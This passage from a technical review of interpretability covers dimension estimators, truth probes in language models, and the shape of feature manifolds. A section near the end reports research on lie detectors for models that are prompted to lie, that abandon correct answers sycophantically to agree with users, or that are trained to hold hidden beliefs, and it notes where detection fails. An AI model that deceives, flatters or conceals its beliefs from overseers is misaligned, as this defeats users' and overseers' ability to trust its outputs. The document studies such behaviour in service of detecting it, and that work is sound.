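and is complete at twice that number of words, because Gride also uses the neighbour at k/2. With 10,000 activations and k = 128, it begins at 78 words. The switch came where the formula predicts at every scale they tested in Qwen3-8B, and the other models showed the same pattern.

This explains a reversal that Osman and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. In ordinary text, nouns appeared to have a much higher dimension than prepositions. But the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions, so the typical noun had about four examples and the typical preposition over 200. At k = 128, the estimator was therefore measuring distances between different nouns, but variation around single prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, the estimated dimension was higher for prepositions.

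Too few prompts lower the participation ratio. For P prompts and Q recorded coordinates, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true).

Researchers can record all of a language model's coordinates, so the 1/Q term drops out. A true ratio of 50 is then estimated as 33 with 100 prompts and as 48 with 1,000. When this error is present, the estimate keeps rising as prompts are added. Chun and colleagues correct it by leaving out the terms in which an activation is paired with itself. They tested the correction on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, and the corrected ratio stayed nearly constant as they reduced the sample. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at every layer but kept the same overall pattern across layers.

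TwoNN also underestimates the dimension when samples are small. Ansuini and colleagues treat its values above about 20 as lower bounds, and Schulte and Rügamer show that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension. Noise has the opposite effect, because small random differences spread in every direction and dominate the distances between close neighbours. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of an artificial dataset with added noise. Language model activations contain no measurement noise, but irrelevant differences between prompts can also inflate the estimate. Repeating the estimate on random subsets, as Ansuini and colleagues did, increases the distances between neighbours and shows whether the result depends on scale.

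A few very large coordinates can make the measured dimension too low. In the earlier example, multiplying one of the variance-1 coordinates by ten raises its variance to 100, and the participation ratio again drops from 3.6 to 1.2. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) warns that stretching one coordinate far enough makes the measured intrinsic dimension one, because that coordinate then determines which points are neighbours. The signs of this error are a first component that depends almost entirely on one or two coordinates, and a dimension count that jumps when the researcher rescales or removes them.

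Using a single prompt template also makes the dimension look low. Joshi and colleagues used addition prompts of the form "What is x plus y?", with x from 0 to 99 and y from 1 to 50, so only two numbers vary across all 5,000 prompts. If the model treats nearby numbers similarly, its activations must lie near a surface of at most two dimensions, however complicated its computation is. Baroni and colleagues found that dimension varied largely with input length, and was highest for 100-word passages and lower for sentences of 8 to 18 words. The remedy is to pool activations from several templates and see whether the measured dimension rises. If it does, centring each template's activations separately shows how much of the rise comes from the templates' different averages.

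### The whole cloud and a single task

An estimate of 20 dimensions for ordinary text covers everything that distinguishes one passage from similar ones, including its subject, grammar and last word. It doesn't show which of these a particular task uses.

A low estimate for the whole cloud could still limit the intrinsic dimension of task features. If all the activations lay on a smooth 20-dimensional manifold, any feature that varied smoothly across it would have an intrinsic dimension of at most 20, for the same reason that a Lipschitz layer cannot raise the dimension. But the estimates around 20 are closer to lower bounds, so this limit is unreliable. It is also far above the one or two dimensions that the hypotheses propose for truth or weekdays, and it doesn't restrict embedding dimension, as VGG-16 showed.

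A task can also depend on a direction along which activations hardly vary. Adding a sixth direction with variance 0.01 to the eigenvalues 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 leaves the participation ratio at 3.6, but a later layer with a large weight on that direction could still compute its answer from it alone. A researcher who kept only enough components to explain 95% of the variance would then discard the feature.

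*How to track your tangent space* studies a network for which the right answer is available. The 16-dimensional network learned two tasks at once, adding numbers modulo 53 and reproducing a list of eight numbers. Holding one task's inputs at zero while varying the other's showed that addition used four dimensions and the list used eight. Counting dimensions over all the activations together would have mixed the two tasks.

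Dividing the cloud into small regions doesn't necessarily show how many dimensions it fills either. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as thousands of regions with ten dimensions each. They didn't measure that number but chose it as a practical compromise between detail and computation.

Measuring how many dimensions a task's concept fills requires prompts that vary the concept, enough examples of each value to average out other differences, and a comparison with shuffled labels. The mean activations for each value may still differ because of features that correlate with the concept. If true statements are shorter than false ones, for example, the difference in length would add a dimension unrelated to truth. Separating length from truth requires labels for both and a probe.

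## Finding a labelled concept's subspace, with truth as the example

Truth is a good concept for learning the procedure because it has two values and labelled examples are easy to write. But the results are hard to interpret, because many other properties of a sentence tend to correlate with its truth.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed an experiment that many later studies follow. They used templates to generate sets of short, unambiguous statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets contain statements of the English meanings of Spanish words, statements negated with "not", or pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". Each set has one topic and one sentence form, so little varies within it except truth.

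They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the full stop. They chose that position after a patching experiment, in which replacing a false statement's activations over the last word and the full stop with those from a matching true statement shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE". In the two larger models, the first two principal components of the recorded activations, computed without labels, separated true statements from false ones. The separation was this clear because the templates held nearly everything else constant. In ordinary text, subject and grammar would dominate the variance, and finding truth would require labels.

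### Two ways to fit a direction

Logistic regression searches for weights w and a constant b that make

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The difference-in-means probe needs no search. It subtracts the centroid of the false statements from the centroid of the true ones,

θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

and classifies a new activation by its position along θ.

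The two methods can find quite different directions. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth, t, is 1 or −1 and moves the activation along (1, 0). An unrelated feature, f, such as whether the statement is about Europe, is 2 or −2 and moves the activation along (1, 1). The activation is then (t + f, f).

| Statement | Activation | First coordinate | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
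| True, f = 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, f = −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, f = 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, f = −2 | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The centroids are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ points exactly along the direction in which truth moves the activation. But reading along θ gives t + f, which has the wrong sign in two of the four rows. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels f and classifies every row correctly. Adding (1, −1) to an activation is a poor way to change truth, though, because it lowers f by 1 as well as raising t by 2. This is an example of Yao, Li and Liu's warning that the direction for reading a concept may not be the direction for changing it.

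Marks and Tegmark show that if the activations for true statements and for false statements have the same covariance Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. They therefore treat θ as the better guess at the feature itself, and apply the correction Σ⁻¹ only when classifying new examples of the same kind as the training data.

Their interventions mostly support this choice. They fitted directions to city statements and their negations, added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as confident in "TRUE" as it is for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the largest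 model the scores were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61, and logistic regression was slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

### Ruling out memorisation

A linear probe can fit almost any labels when it has fewer training examples than coordinates, as the overfitted year probe showed, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on held-out statements. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels gives a baseline. Held-out accuracy should then fall to about 50%. If it stays higher, the evaluation has a flaw, such as using the test set to pick the best of 32 layers.

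Shuffling doesn't expose every shortcut. If most statements about Chicago are true in both the training and test sets, a probe can score well just by recognising the city. Hewitt and Liang measured how well probes can exploit this kind of regularity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word.

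Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the network is also much better at fitting random tags, its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are no reason to think that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly.

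*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. A high control score therefore shows that a probe can memorise tags, but it may not have done so on the real task.

A control is most informative when it tests for the shortcut a probe could take on that dataset. For statements about cities, the control would assign each city a random label and use the same label in every statement about that city. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will restore the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more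 often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position.

The probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every pair backwards.

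The most demanding control is to fit a probe on one topic and sentence form and test it on another. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to comparisons using "larger than" and "smaller than". In the two larger models, these probes were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words with every method of fitting the direction. Memorised words or a shared topic can hardly explain this, because the two sets have neither in common.

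### More than one dimension

A concept with many values may need several directions. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) gave an early procedure for finding how many. The procedure multiplies each activation by a matrix with d rows, so that the probe receives only d numbers, and trains the matrix and the probe together. The researcher raises d until held-out accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best achievable. Hernandez and Andreas used a margin of five percentage points.

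They applied this to ELMo and to BERT, an early transformer with 768 coordinates per activation. Distinguishing 45 parts of speech took 4 to 10 dimensions, and naming the grammatical relation between two words took 3 to 6. Predicting which words have such a relation took 11 to 21. The random version of the part-of-speech task needed at least 128 dimensions in all but one tested layer, so the low counts are not just a property of the activations as a whole.

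Hernandez and Andreas used a small neural network as their probe, so these counts show that the information lies in a flat subspace, but not that a linear function can extract it from that subspace. Linear probes did slightly worse on most tasks. They also found some evidence that BERT uses these subspaces. When they removed three dimensions that distinguish verb forms, BERT became worse at choosing the form that agrees with the subject, but was nearly as likely as before to predict a verb.

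Raising d doesn't help a linear probe of truth find more directions. A yes-or-no probe has a single weight vector, so it uses only one direction, however many dimensions its input has. Finding others requires a nonlinear probe, a second label, or a method that ranks directions by their relation to the label.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used the last of these methods with partial least squares, which selects directions one at a time by how strongly they covary with the label. They gave the models correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and recorded the activation at the last token. In 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, probe accuracy peaked at two to eight dimensions and then fell. For the smallest model, GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.72 with one dimension, 0.76 with three and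 0.62 with 32.

Correctness itself may occupy fewer than two to eight dimensions, because a probe can use extra dimensions to cancel other features. In the example above, truth moves the activation along a single direction. Yet a probe restricted to the difference in means, which is the first direction partial least squares selects for a yes-or-no label, performs at chance. Adding a second dimension gives perfect accuracy because the probe can then cancel f. The extra dimensions in the 11 models may serve the same purpose, and they raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.07. Cho and colleagues leave open what the individual dimensions represent.

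Other results from the same study suggest a very simple structure. Nonlinear classifiers, including nearest neighbours and kernel methods, came within 0.02 of the linear probe's AUROC in nine models. Assigning each answer to the nearer of two centroids, one for each class, worked as well as a trained probe, and using two or three centroids per class made the results worse. The correct answers therefore seem to form one cluster and the incorrect ones another. In five models, Cho and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of dimensions that they could swap between a correct and an incorrect answer to flip the prediction. Swapping one to five dimensions worked best.

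### Why "not" adds a dimension

A second label, for whether the statement contains a negation, reveals a dimension that truth labels alone can miss. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, model an activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G is a general truth direction. The direction t_P also separates true statements from false ones, but a "not" in the sentence swaps the two sides.

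The product τp is 1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It therefore indicates whether the named city is in the named country, regardless of negation. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a feature of this kind.

The formula also predicts when a probe for affirmative statements will work on negated ones. The difference between true and false centroids is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths g and q, the cosine of the angle between these two differences is

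(g² − q²) / (g² + q²).

A probe fitted to affirmative statements therefore transfers if g is larger than q, performs at chance if they are equal, and gets the answers backwards if q is larger.

Bürger and colleagues tested the model on layer 12 activations from LLaMA3-8B for about 45,000 statements. To isolate truth, they subtracted each topic's mean activation, averaged the activations for its true and false statements separately, and ran PCA on the averages. For affirmative statements on six topics, the first component explained about 60% of the variance, compared with the 17% expected if the variance were spread evenly over the six possible dimensions. When they included negated statements, the first two components explained more than 60%, and their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" and "or" produced no significant third component.

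The topics share these two dimensions, but a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities after Bürger and colleagues removed both. Directions specific to one topic evidently exist too, which is one reason to fit a probe on several topics at once. Logistic regression fitted to all topics but one was 94.5% accurate on the topic left out. On statements with "and" or "or", which were not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 70.2%, while a method built on t_G reached 75.1%.

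The number of dimensions also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%, which by the formula gives a cosine of about −0.6. As expected from a negative cosine, probes fitted to affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, the two directions explained about 33% each, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. The two-dimensional description therefore fits some layers better than others. Marks and Tegmark found the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the two differences pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally aligned.

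### Truth or something that goes with it

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised an influential objection to truth probes after finding that a probe other researchers had trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". According to Bürger and colleagues, they concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. The two-direction model supports this conclusion for early layers, because a probe fitted there to affirmative statements mostly detects association. It is harder to tell whether t_G, too, tracks something that merely correlates with truth.

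One candidate is plausibility. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a statement about cities correlates at 0.85 with the probability the model assigns to it, and the correlation is 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. But the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated statements, because the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either a very likely or a less likely token. These plausibility probes did worse than chance on some of the sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Truth probes that work on such sets must therefore detect something other than plausibility.

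The intervention results are less clear-cut. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 at making the model treat false Spanish statements as true, not far below the truth direction's 0.85. But the test used statements for which truth and probability nearly coincide. Repeating it on negated statements would better distinguish the two explanations.

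Topic and sentence length are easier to rule out. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words excludes a shared topic. For TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.54, and that balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers lowered their probe's performance by only 1.3%. A probe also reached 0.926 on paraphrases of answers to unseen questions.

TruthfulQA offers another test of plausibility, because many people believe its wrong answers. When asked how likely an answer was to be true, four models gave estimates with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.64, while probes on their activations reached 0.80 to 0.94. The probes therefore detect something that the models' stated confidence does not reflect. But probes fitted to TruthfulQA mostly failed on other datasets, so they may have learned something peculiar to that benchmark, such as a more cautious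 tone in its correct answers.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) replies directly to Levinstein and Herrmann, proposing that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold because 0.5 is chance performance. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes to a statement and weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks.

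None of these replies separates truth from agreement with most texts. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" because they use simple, uncontroversial statements.

### How training could produce a truth direction

A model of how truth directions form suggests that agreement with the text may be enough. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are right, and in the rest both are random. A model that detects a wrong first attribute can lower its confidence in the second. With many possible attributes, the saving in prediction error is

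−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

It is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the simplest version of the model, a single attention layer does the detecting. For each subject, it adds the expected attribute and subtracts the subject. For each attribute, it adds the subject to which the attribute belongs and subtracts the attribute. If all these terms have length 1, "France, Paris" contributes

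(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0.

"France, Rome" contributes (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome). These four terms are perpendicular to one another, so their sum has length 2.

No linear probe can separate the two cases yet, because the true sequences lie in the middle of the false ones. The normalisation step changes this by scaling every vector to the same length. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 1 and is identical in all sequences. After scaling to length 1, that part still has length 1 in a true sequence but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, in a false one, so a linear probe along it can tell them apart. Scaling also makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true first one.

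A version of the model that learned all its weights from data that were 99% true memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. The linear truth code appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. It didn't appear when every training sequence was true, because it wouldn't have improved the model's predictions.

The account requires false statements to occur together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this with labels for about 71,000 events in news articles, and found that two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that nobody was hurt would count as "false". More convincing evidence comes from a test on Llama 3 8B, in which the right answer to a factual prompt was 4.55 times less probable after two false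 sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements tended to raise the probability again.

In this toy model, "true" means only that the attribute is the usual one for that subject in the training data. A direction that separates true from false on new examples and affects the model's predictions can therefore develop from agreement with memorised text alone. The toy model doesn't show that large models work this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues present it as one possible mechanism among several. But the result means that accurate probes and successful interventions are not enough to answer the remaining part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection.

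### Where a truth direction carries over

Recent tests of whether truth probes transfer between domains have had mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) fitted a separate probe to each of several datasets in three models. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and only probes with similar directions transferred. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word for that threshold, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

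*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

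Poulis and colleagues varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Their tasks range from checking one city's location to counting how many of five cities are in a given country, and from one arithmetic operation to three.

| Probe fitted to | Tested on | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Simple city statements, including "not" and "and" | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
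| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 | Poulis and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | Three other question-answering sets | 0.39–0.66 | Cho and colleagues |
| Several sets jointly | A set left out of training | 0.73–0.91 | Cho and colleagues |
| Any of five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |

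Whether a probe transfers doesn't depend only on subject matter. A probe fitted to sums works on cities, but one fitted to a counting task fails on a longer version of that task. Poulis and colleagues suggest that truth directions fail when checking a statement requires keeping track of intermediate results. They didn't measure whether the model could judge these statements correctly, so in some cases there may have been no truth value for a probe to find. That can't fully explain the counting result, because a probe fitted to the five-city task reached 0.82.

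The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A direction fitted to bare statements may therefore not be the one a model uses when asked to judge whether they are true.

Fitting one probe to several domains often restores performance. Ying and colleagues found that a probe fitted to all their domains did well on each, and concluded that general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs of domains fails. But this result could also occur without a shared direction. If truth moved activations along (1, 0) in one domain and along (0, 1) in another, a probe along (1, 1) would work in both. Testing on a domain left out of training avoids this problem, so the 0.73 to 0.91 that Cho and colleagues report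 is better evidence for a shared direction. The gain appeared only in the instruction-tuned models, all of which had at least 1 billion parameters, while GPT-2 models stayed close to chance.

Steering activations along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. Ying and colleagues infer that a model may encode a general truth direction without using it to produce true answers.

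They also report that one measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test data, so the formula gives the correlation between the probes' outputs on those data. If one probe classifies the test set well, another whose outputs closely track it will too, so the result is closer to restating transfer than explaining it. It is still useful because it shows that two probes can look unrelated by ordinary cosine when they give nearly the same outputs.

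The geometry of truth depends on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, and not only on the text a model first trains on. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes fitted to four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after. The smaller Llama models and the Qwen models showed a similar drop.

### From true statements to lies

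The wish to detect lies has motivated much of this work. A lie detector must identify what the model represents as true even when its output contradicts it. Bürger and colleagues reported early success in role-playing scenarios that gave LLaMA3-8B a reason to lie. Their detector classified 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies with about 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

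Larger tests have been less favourable. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

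In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that the detectors improved with model capability when a prompt induced the lying. The detectors performed much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The only one that still performed well read the models' written reasoning, and the method used to verify the hidden beliefs partly favoured that detector.

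*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Truth directions do best on accuracy. Within one kind of statement, a linear probe on a few dimensions is highly accurate, and nonlinear probes add almost nothing. Uniformity holds across simple facts in similar prompts, at least in the middle and later layers, but not across multi-step checks, changes of instruction or sycophantic answers. The evidence on use is mixed, and tests of coherence have covered little beyond simple negation. There is therefore good evidence that truth is low-dimensional and linearly readable within a domain and across closely related ones, but not that a single truth direction covers everything a model says.

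Truth also has too few values to show a feature's shape. Its two centroids lie on a straight line whether the model stores truth along a ray, in a plane or on a curve. Distinguishing these shapes requires a concept with more values, such as dates, numbers or days of the week.

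## Deciding whether the structure is flat or curved

When a concept has many values, researchers have enough points to look for a shape. They usually start by plotting the centroids on the first two or three principal components, and the result is often a curve. Bhalla and colleagues found curves for every concept they plotted this way. It is easy to read too much into such plots, because an arch or a wave can appear even when the underlying quantity runs along a straight line.

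### How a line turns into an arch

Ecologists know this problem as the horseshoe effect, which *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* describes as a linear gradient appearing as a curve. Suppose they sample soil microbes at sites that differ only in acidity. Sites with similar acidity share many species, but sites that differ enough share none. Many dissimilarity measures give the same value to all pairs of sites with no shared species, however much their acidity differs. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* attributes the curve to this saturation.

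Multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match a given table, can make points on a line look curved if the distance measure levels off. Three points at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line have distances 1, 1 and 2, and scaling puts them back on a line. If we replace each distance d with 1 − e^−d, which is close to d for small distances but never exceeds 1, the distances become 0.63, 0.63 and 0.86. Three points on a line can't have these distances, so scaling puts the middle point 0.46 away from the line through the other two.

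Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the shape for many evenly spaced points and the same formula. A point at position x, between 0 and 1, gets coordinates approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

The first coordinate rises along almost the whole ordering, while the second rises to a peak in the middle and then falls. Plotted together, they trace an arch whose ends turn slightly inwards. Diaconis and colleagues were trying to explain a plot of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, based on 669 votes in 2005, which showed one horseshoe for each party. They add that the shape doesn't depend on the exact sines and cosines. A general property of such tables, total positivity, guarantees that the first coordinate increases along the ordering and the second has a single peak.

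PCA only rotates and projects activations, so it can't bend a straight line, and an arch in the plot reflects a real bend in the activations. But the bend may mean only that activations become less similar as the values they represent get further apart, which is how Karkada and colleagues explain the curves that word statistics produce. Gurnee and colleagues show that even the ripples in character-count curves appear when vectors that resemble only their neighbours have to fit into a few dimensions. An arch is therefore no evidence that the model tracks a second quantity, that the ends of the curve join up, or that later layers use the curve.

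PCA can also produce waves when the data contain no oscillation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) summarises work by Shinn on these "phantom oscillations", which can come from noise, from smoothness along a continuum such as time, or from small misalignments between observations. Typically, each component has its own frequency, and the lower-frequency components explain more of the variance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, argue more generally that PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, which need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

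This signature shows that smoothness alone could have produced the curve. It doesn't prove that the curve is spurious, since the loops that Karkada and colleagues predict for months have it too. A pattern that smoothness can't produce is more informative. *From Neurons to Neutrons* reports one in a network trained on nuclear physics. The network's representations separated even proton numbers from odd ones, so neighbouring numbers fell on opposite sides.

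### Better evidence than a plot

One simple test is to check whether a supposed loop closes. If seven values are evenly spaced on a circle, the distance from the last back to the first should equal the distance between neighbours, whereas on a line it should be six times as long. In the first two coordinates of the horseshoe above, this distance is about three and a half times the average distance between neighbours. The weekday rings pass the test because their gaps range from 44 to 60 degrees, so none is wide enough to be an opening.

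As with any flexible fit, a second test is whether the shape predicts where left-out values belong. Comparisons between shapes also need to account for flexibility. A circle uses two functions of the value, a cosine and a sine, so it will nearly always fit better than a line, which uses one. A fairer comparison is an open curve that also uses two, such as a parabola. Another option is to compare shapes by their Bayesian evidence, which penalises flexibility that the data don't require.

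### Ten digits, three shapes

An invented example with ten digits shows why all this matters. Suppose that the centroid for digit n is at

(n/4, cos 36n°, sin 36n°),

so that the digits climb a helix, with a line in the first coordinate and a circle in the other two. Neighbouring digits are 0.67 apart. The table compares five fits, each of which predicts all three coordinates as weighted sums of the listed functions plus a constant. The last column leaves digit 9 out of the fit and gives the distance between its predicted and actual positions.

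| Fit | Functions of n | Variance explained, all ten digits | Error for digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | n | 55% | 1.70 |
| Parabola | n, n² | 86% | 1.57 |
| Circle | cos 36n°, sin 36n° | 88% | 1.25 |
| Cubic curve | n, n², n³ | 98% | 1.04 |
| Line plus circle | n, cos 36n°, sin 36n° | 100% | 0 |

The circle explains far more variance than the line, but this is not strong evidence for a circle. A parabola, which never closes, explains almost as much with the same number of functions. The cubic curve, with as many functions as the line plus circle, explains 98% of the variance. Only the held-out digit shows that the cubic is wrong, since its prediction for digit 9 is off by more than one and a half times the distance between neighbours.

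The correct shape predicts digit 9 exactly only because the example has no noise. With a random error of 0.1 in every coordinate, it would typically miss by about 0.3, still much less than the other shapes do. Holding out a middle digit is a weaker test, because any reasonable curve can pass close to a missing point that has known points on both sides. If digit 5 is held out instead, the cubic misses it by only 0.26 and the circle by 0.18.

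The closure test also needs care. Digits 9 and 0 are 2.33 apart, three and a half times the distance between neighbours, and a horseshoe of seven values would give the same ratio. The circle is visible only after subtracting the steady drift along the first coordinate, which shrinks the gap between 9 and 0 to 0.62, the same as every other gap.

### Supervised multi-dimensional scaling

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the comparison of shapes into a standard procedure:

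1. Give each activation a label y between 0 and 1. For dates, 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1.
2. Write each candidate shape as a formula for the distance between two labels. If the labels differ by δ, the distance is δ on a line, 2 sin(πδ/2) on a semicircle and 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)) on a circle. For separate clusters, it is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones.
3. Use ordinary multidimensional scaling to find target points with these distances, in three dimensions.
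4. Fit a linear map W from the activations to the target points, with a small penalty on large weights.
5. Apply W to held-out activations and measure how far their distances are from the ideal distances dᵢⱼ.

The measure in the last step is the stress,

S = Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

summed over all pairs of held-out activations. A perfect fit has a stress of 0. The fourth step is an ordinary linear probe, except that it predicts a position on the candidate shape instead of the label itself.

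Tiblias and colleagues tested the method on short problems about time. One prompt gives the date each of three people took a bus and asks who was first. The label is the date for the correct answer. For dates, the circle had the lowest stress in all seven models they compared by repeated resampling. Durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmic line best, although Tiblias and colleagues caution that the labels were logarithmically spaced. For prompts that said people were born on the days of historical events, a semicircle fitted best in the instruction-tuned models.

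The shape also depended on the question. When the prompt gave the same kind of statements about dates but asked who did something in spring or autumn, the representations at the end of the prompt formed four clusters, one for each season. A researcher who looked only at the date task would have concluded that the model stores dates on a circle in every context.

The winning margins were often small. The table gives the stress for dates in three instruction-tuned models and for times of day in one of them, converted from the logarithms that Tiblias and colleagues report. The last row is a baseline calculated for points scattered at random in three dimensions, using the best overall scale. The labels for these points are spread evenly and unrelated to position.

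| Data | Line | Semicircle | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Dates, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.091 | 0.065 | 0.057 |
| Dates, Gemma-2-2B | 0.134 | 0.093 | 0.074 |
| Times of day, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Random points | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The circle fits better in the baseline, even though the points contain no information, because distances on a circle vary less around their average than distances on a line. This probably explains the result for times of day, where the circle also fit better but its stress was hardly lower than for random points. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, the circle's stress rose only from 0.30 to 0.37 in Llama and from 0.35 to 0.38 in Qwen. They did find a clear circle earlier in the prompt, at the last token of the time.

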